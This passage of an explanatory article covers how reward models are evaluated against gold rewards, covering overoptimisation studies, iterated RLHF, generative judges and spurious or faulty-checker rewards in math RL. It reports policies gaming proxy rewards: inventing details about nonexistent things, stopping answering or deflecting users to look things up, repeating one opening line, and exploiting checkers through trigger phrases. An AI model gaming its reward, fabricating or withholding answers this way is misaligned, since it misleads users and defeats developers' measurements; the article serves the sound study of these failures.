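Only PPAC puts the rewards in the intended order on both tasks. STARC's distances of 1.32 and 0.67 for a shaped reward should be zero in theory, so they must be estimation errors like those in Reacher. TAC gives the first four rewards the same score, presumably because an expert's trajectories are so much better than the rejected ones that even a flawed reward separates them. However, the researchers chose the intended order themselves, and the tables don't compare the scores with the returns of policies trained on the five rewards.

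The constant reward scored −0.94 in DoorKey, although a reward without information should score about 0. This may be because an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so better policies finish sooner and collect a positive constant fewer times. If so, a constant penalty would have scored close to +0.94. The random reward's −0.93 in HalfCheetah must have another cause, perhaps chance in which random reward was drawn.

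Assuming an optimal expert suits these tests, because the preferred trajectories came from a well-trained policy and the rejected ones from an earlier stage of the same training run. It doesn't suit most preference data, where the preferred clip is often only the better of two poor ones and both may come from the same policy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of Q is unreliable with too few comparisons, and that a high score validates a reward only for behaviour the trajectories cover. Mirage would probably score close to 1, because policies ranging from mediocre to expert would seldom visit the false goal.

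## What stands in for the true reward in language models?

For a language model that gives advice or tells stories, researchers use a large reward model trained on human judgements in place of the true reward, and call it the gold reward model. In mathematics, a program can check whether the final answer is correct, so they don't need a stand-in.

### How the gold-model design works

The design comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It has five steps:

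1. A language model writes two answers to each prompt.
2. The gold model scores both answers and marks the one with the higher score as preferred.
3. A second, usually smaller reward model, the proxy, learns to predict these labels.
4. The experimenter optimises a policy on the proxy's scores.
5. The gold model scores the policy's answers.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion, and most policies had 1.2 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and the researchers kept a tenth of them for testing. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is generally much larger than the proxy to reproduce a problem with human preferences, which are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

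In this design, the gold model provides error-free labels, so the policies trained on proxies are zero-error reference policies. If they perform poorly, wrong labels can't be the reason. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random according to the gold model's confidence, but the results were noisier.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the probabilities of the policy's answers move away from those of the starting model. The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, where the model writes n answers and the experimenter keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Its KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the rise in the gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit well for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement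 learning (RL):

$$R_{bon} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{RL} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation. In both formulas, the gold score rises and then falls. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/2β. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score has risen by 1 at its peak, where d = 2, and is back to its starting value at d = 4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000 and found that it still matched, so they hadn't chosen it to fit the later data.

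Larger proxies and more labels led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped, but training on the same labels four times didn't. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of the number of labels. It adds that later work often takes the proxy as given, without examining how far a policy can move given the preference data used to train that proxy.

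### The missing reference policy

The loss that a proxy causes can be much smaller than the difference between the proxy's score and the gold score. Suppose the gold scores of a model's answers follow a standard normal distribution, and the proxy's score is the gold score plus independent noise with the same distribution. If we pick the best of 256 answers by proxy score, the winner has a proxy score of about 4.0 on average. Half of this is noise, so its gold score is about 2.0. Picking by gold score would have given about 2.8. The proxy therefore overstates the winner's gold score by about 2.0, but using it lowers the gold score we get by about 0.8.

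Gao and colleagues use the same noise model to show that independent noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall, because a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when more length no longer improves the answer.

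To measure the loss caused by the proxy, the experimenter has to train a policy on the gold scores with the same algorithm and budget. The main text of Gao and colleagues' paper reports no such policy. Suppose a policy's gold score rises from 0 to 1 and then drops to 0.6 while its proxy score keeps rising. We can attribute the drop to the proxy, because the optimiser had already found a better policy. The height of the peak is harder to explain, because without a gold-trained policy we can't tell whether a poor proxy or a weak optimiser limited it. If a gold-trained policy reached 1.1, the proxy would have lowered the peak only slightly, but if it reached 3, the proxy would have prevented most of the possible gain.

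With best-of-n sampling, the reference policy needs no training because the experimenter can pick from the same n answers by gold score. With reinforcement learning, it requires another training run with a large, slow reward model, as Razin and colleagues did in 2025.

### Several rounds of labels

In practice, developers often collect new labels on the current policy's answers and train a new proxy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, proxies of 70 or 160 million and a policy of 410 million. In each round, the gold model labelled answers to 1,000 prompts, and the policy then trained for 6,000 steps against the new proxy. Most results are averages over eight seeds.

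In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting level once the KL divergence passed about 200. With labels from several rounds, it stayed above its starting level. The best variant trained each proxy on all labels collected so far and restarted the policy from the original model every round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover if they had already exploited a proxy.

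Labels on the policy's newer answers seem to help even when the total number of labels doesn't grow. Using all labels gives the fourth proxy about four times as many as the first, so quantity alone could explain that proxy's improvement. But another variant kept the number constant by sampling from all four rounds, and it also did much better than a single round.

The gains became small after the third round. Gao and colleagues had predicted a similar pattern. In their formula, splitting the same total distance d into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold score, so the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The formula assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, so it applies only loosely when the policy restarts.

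Wolf and colleagues didn't train a policy on the gold model, so the cause of the plateau is unclear. Errors in the later proxies may still limit the policy, or a policy of this size may have little left to gain from any reward. The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed over the rounds but never closed, so the proxies' errors probably still matter, though we can't say how much.

They also compared the distributions of the proxy's and the gold model's scores, after rescaling both to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This can reveal differences among the highest scores that don't show up in the averages. But it doesn't account for which answer got which score, so if the scores are distributed symmetrically, a reward and its exact opposite have a distance of zero, which is impossible under EPIC and STARC.

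### Accurate judges and useful rewards

Many tests of reward models don't train a policy. They use fixed pairs of answers and measure how often the model gives the better answer the higher score. reWordBench, for instance, rewrites the inputs without changing which answer is better and checks whether the reward model stays accurate. These tests take little compute and can expose a reward model that depends on wording, but they don't include the answers that a policy would find by optimising against the model.

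*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses a gold model with 32 billion parameters in place of the true reward. The gold model was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as better. It then labelled further pairs to train smaller judges. These judges are generative reward models, meaning language models that read two answers and write a verdict. "Answer-Only" judges give the verdict immediately, while "Thinking" judges write out their reasoning first. Policies then wrote pairs of new stories and were trained on the judges' verdicts.

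With a 4-billion-parameter Thinking judge, a policy's gold rating rose to 803 Elo points, then fell to 501 while the policy was still learning from the judge's preferences. On the usual Elo scale, a gap that size means the gold model would score the earlier policy's story higher about 85% of the time. A policy trained with an untrained version of the same judge ended at 542, so training the judge had not helped by the end of the run.

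Thinking judges agreed with the gold model on fixed pairs more often than Answer-Only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the Answer-Only judge reached the higher peak. The two kinds of judge also differed in training method, so the reasoning may not have caused the difference. In another experiment, training with a Thinking judge that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than training with a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate.

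The result depends on which model serves as the gold model. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger model to compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the Answer-Only story in 42 of 80 cases, about what chance would give. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best Answer-Only policy began with the same line. A gold model that compares two stories at a time cannot penalise this repetition. The main experiments include no policy trained on the gold model's judgements, so we don't know how much higher the ratings could have gone, or whether such a policy would have repeated itself in the same way.

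Wrong labels also complicate accuracy tests. The gold model agreed with Reddit's votes on 79% of unseen pairs, but we can't work out its true accuracy from that rate without knowing how often the votes are wrong. Its true accuracy is 79% if the votes are always right, but about 91% if they favoured the worse story 15% of the time, independently of the gold model's own mistakes. In that second case, a perfect judge would agree with the votes only 85% of the time.

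The smaller proxy models learned from the gold model's labels rather than from the votes, so errors in the votes don't lower their scores here. To measure how much harm wrong labels do, an experimenter has to compare the gold scores of policies rather than the accuracies of proxies, since training against the less accurate proxy sometimes produces the better policy.

### Checking one gold model against another

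Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, did more than most to check their gold reward, which averages two 8-billion-parameter models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama 3.1. On 444 pairs of answers, these two models agreed with each other 91.4% of the time, and two outside judges from the Gemma 4 family agreed with the gold reward on 85.4% and 86.4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 agreed with it on 87.0% of pairs, excluding those where its choice changed with the order of the answers, or about 79% if each of those counts as half an agreement.

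High agreement makes it unlikely that the results depend on the quirks of a single model. If the two gold models were equally accurate and made independent errors, 91.4% agreement would mean that each was right about 95.5% of the time. But two identical models would agree on every pair, however often they were wrong. Both gold models belong to the Skywork series and were presumably trained on much the same preference data, and all the outside judges are language models too. If all these models shared a bias toward confident but false answers, that bias would not lower their agreement. Gao and colleagues warned that results from this kind of simulation might not apply to people because of correlation between reward models.

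Agreement on individual pairs also doesn't guarantee that the gold reward and the judges rank policies in the same order. The table shows policies that started from the same 1.7-billion-parameter model and were trained for 600 steps with different rewards. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the Gemma judges preferred the trained policy's answer to the starting model's.

| Reward during training | Seeds | Gold score | Win rate | Length in tokens |
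|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 3 | 1.67 | 66.6% | 424 |
| Lower score of two proxies | 2 | 1.78 | 61.4% | 728 |
| Proxy, with gold checks on 8% of answers | 3 | 1.67 | 73.1% | 470 |
| Gold reward | 2 | 2.24 | 75.7% | 525 |

Taking the lower of two proxies' scores raised the gold score slightly but lowered the win rate. The drop in win rate is uncertain because results varied by several points between the two seeds, but it shows why an outside judge is useful even when it agrees with the gold reward on most pairs.

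The last row shows a policy trained on the gold reward, a comparison missing from the main experiments of Gao, Wolf, Raychev and their colleagues. A policy that hadn't improved would win 50% of the time, so training on the gold reward gained 25.7 points and training on the proxy gained 16.6, or 65% as much. In the judges' view, the policy lost 9.1 points by training on the proxy rather than the gold reward. Both runs used the same optimiser, so it can't explain the difference. The gold score would be a biased measure of this loss, since a policy trained on the gold reward also learns to exploit the gold models' errors.

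The gold checks in the third row replaced the proxy's score with the gold score, minus a penalty if the proxy had scored the answer too high. They targeted answers on which two proxies disagreed. Measured by win rate, the checks recovered 71% of the loss from using the proxy, although only about one answer in twelve needed a gold score. Wang and colleagues trained on the gold reward for only one combination of policy and proxy, so we can't split the loss in the same way for the other three.

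For all four combinations, a reported 41% to 66% of the rise in the proxy's score had no matching rise in the gold score. As in the example with 256 answers, this share measures how much the proxy exaggerated the improvement, not a loss in the policy's performance. The gold score mostly levelled off instead of falling.

This levelling off hid some serious failures. The researchers asked the trained policies ordinary factual questions and questions about laws, novels and companies that don't exist. Policies trained on a Qwen proxy invented details about the nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of cases, up from 83% and 95% before training. Policies trained on a Llama proxy stopped answering. One of them answered 35% of the ordinary questions correctly before training and 2% afterwards, mostly because it told people how to look up the answer instead of giving it.

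The gold models could detect at least some of this behaviour, since they scored invented details clearly lower than an admission of uncertainty when comparing the starting models' answers. But the prompts used for the average gold score rarely contained questions of this kind, so even a perfect gold model would have missed the problem, just as an expert's recordings of a maze contain no trace of the false goal in Mirage.

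### When a program can check the answer

For a math problem, the experimenter can give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It removes doubts about whether a gold model scores answers well, but a high score after training can still come from something other than the reward.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics language model, with five different rewards. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a common test. The last column divides each gain by the gain from rewarding correct answers.

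| Answers that get a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points | Share of the gain from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 100% |
| Answers that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 93% |
| Answers that match a label known to be wrong | 24.1 | 83% |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 | 74% |
| Answers in the requested format | 13.8 | 47% |

The random reward is a trivial-reward control. Correct labels scored only 7.7 points higher than random rewards, and the most common answer recovered 5.7 of those points. That is still a good result, but the most common answer looks closer to a perfect replacement for correct labels when both are compared with the untrained model. The experiment also had much less room to reveal the harm from wrong labels than the 29.1-point gain over the untrained model suggests.

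A constant reward is a useful control for robots but would have revealed nothing in Shao and colleagues' experiments. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer gets the same reward, all the differences are zero and the model doesn't change, which they confirmed with a reward that was always 0. Rewarding 0.1%, 30% or 70% of the answers at random led to similar gains, though at different speeds.

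The results depended heavily on the base model. Two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with most of the wrong rewards, but OLMo2 models improved significantly only when correct answers earned the reward. Llama models gained little or got worse with random or incorrect rewards. Two published methods that need few or no correct labels also worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others. A researcher who tested such a method only on Qwen could easily have credited its reward with an improvement that almost any reward would have produced.

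### Why random rewards helped some models

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code in its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, about 65% of its answers contained code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with a wrong or random reward, the share with code rose to about 90% or more.

Writing code more often accounts for only part of the improvement. If answers with code and answers without it had each stayed as accurate as before, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and writing code every time would have added 11.5. The random reward added 21.4 points, so the model must also have become more accurate on at least one of the two kinds of answer, or learned something unrelated to code, such as stating its final answer more clearly.

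Random rewards push each answer up as often as down, but they can still favour some behaviours. In a revised version of the paper from 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far an update can change the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a token's probability can rise or fall by at most 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit of 108%, but the lower limit stops it from falling below 72%. For an unlikely token, both limits apply. Clipping therefore blocks more downward pushes than upward ones for likely tokens, which strengthens the model's existing habits. If those habits include a good way of solving problems, accuracy rises.

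Contamination is another possible explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on faulty checkers, reports a test in which models saw the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had to complete it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B, so it had evidently seen many of them before. In the same line of work, only correct rewards led to stable gains on a new test that the model couldn't have seen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that training with random or wrong rewards switches the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. This would also explain how a model could have seen the problems and still start at only 49.4% accuracy.

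Shao and colleagues' own results partly fit this account. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the random reward raised accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 4.5 points is little more than one problem.

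Memory of the test can't easily explain all later results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards and replaced the questions with sequences of random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real test questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Random tokens without the instruction had a sharply different effect. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The training contained no real questions, so it can't have taught the model to solve them. It may have strengthened a way of working that the instruction triggers. Part of the gain could also come from format. The instruction tells the model how to mark its final answer, and the initial accuracy of 20.5% could mean that the model often failed to do so.

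This contrasts with the flat results for OLMo-2 in 2025, but the two experiments used different model versions and prompts. In the 2026 experiment, one OLMo-2 version also changed more than another when both were trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. It is therefore too general to conclude that OLMo doesn't respond to random rewards.

The role of clipping is also disputed. *Checking the Checkers* cites work finding that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, and that stronger models outside the Qwen family can also benefit from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly affects entropy, the amount of variety in the model's answers. The study's training data aren't among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, but the model could still have memorised the test. The explanations are compatible,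 and the studies differ too much to say how much each contributes.

The starting accuracy of 49.4% is also a problem. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting accuracies in several reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised results for the same models, and listed *Spurious Rewards* among the papers with a discrepancy. They argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt can achieve without training. Shao and colleagues themselves found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B is very sensitive to its prompt, and that even an irrelevant prompt can raise its starting accuracy considerably. If a better prompt brought the untrained model to 65%, for example, the final accuracies of 78.5% with correct answers and 70.8% with random rewards would be gains of 13.5 and 5.8 points. Random rewards would then produce 43% of the gain from correct answers, instead of 74%.

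### When the checker makes mistakes

Checkers can reject a correct answer written in an unusual way or accept a wrong one. Suppose a checker accepts a share t of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones. A policy that is right with probability p then gets an average reward of

$$f + (t - f)p$$

If t is 0.9 and f is 0.2, a policy that is always right gets 0.9 and one that is always wrong gets 0.2, so correct answers still earn more. If t equals f, the reward is unrelated to correctness, as with coin tosses. If t is smaller than f, wrong answers earn more, yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 24.1 points when only wrong answers were rewarded. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that a model's strong existing habits can override this calculation.

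The formula also treats f as fixed, which is safe only if the checker's mistakes are random. If the checker accepts any answer that contains a certain phrase, f may be close to zero at first because the model rarely uses the phrase. As training makes the phrase more common, f can rise to 1, and the model then gets full reward without solving anything. A low error rate before training is therefore weak evidence that a checker is safe to optimise against.

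Models differ in whether they find a phrase that exploits a faulty checker. *Checking the Checkers* reports that a policy too weak to produce the trigger phrase can't exploit it, and that Llama-3.1-8B, unlike Qwen models of a similar size, resisted exploiting a checker even after researchers primed it to do so. An experimenter who tests a faulty checker on one model can't assume it will work as well for another. Each base model needs its own runs with a correct checker and with random rewards, preferably on problems written after the model's training data were collected.
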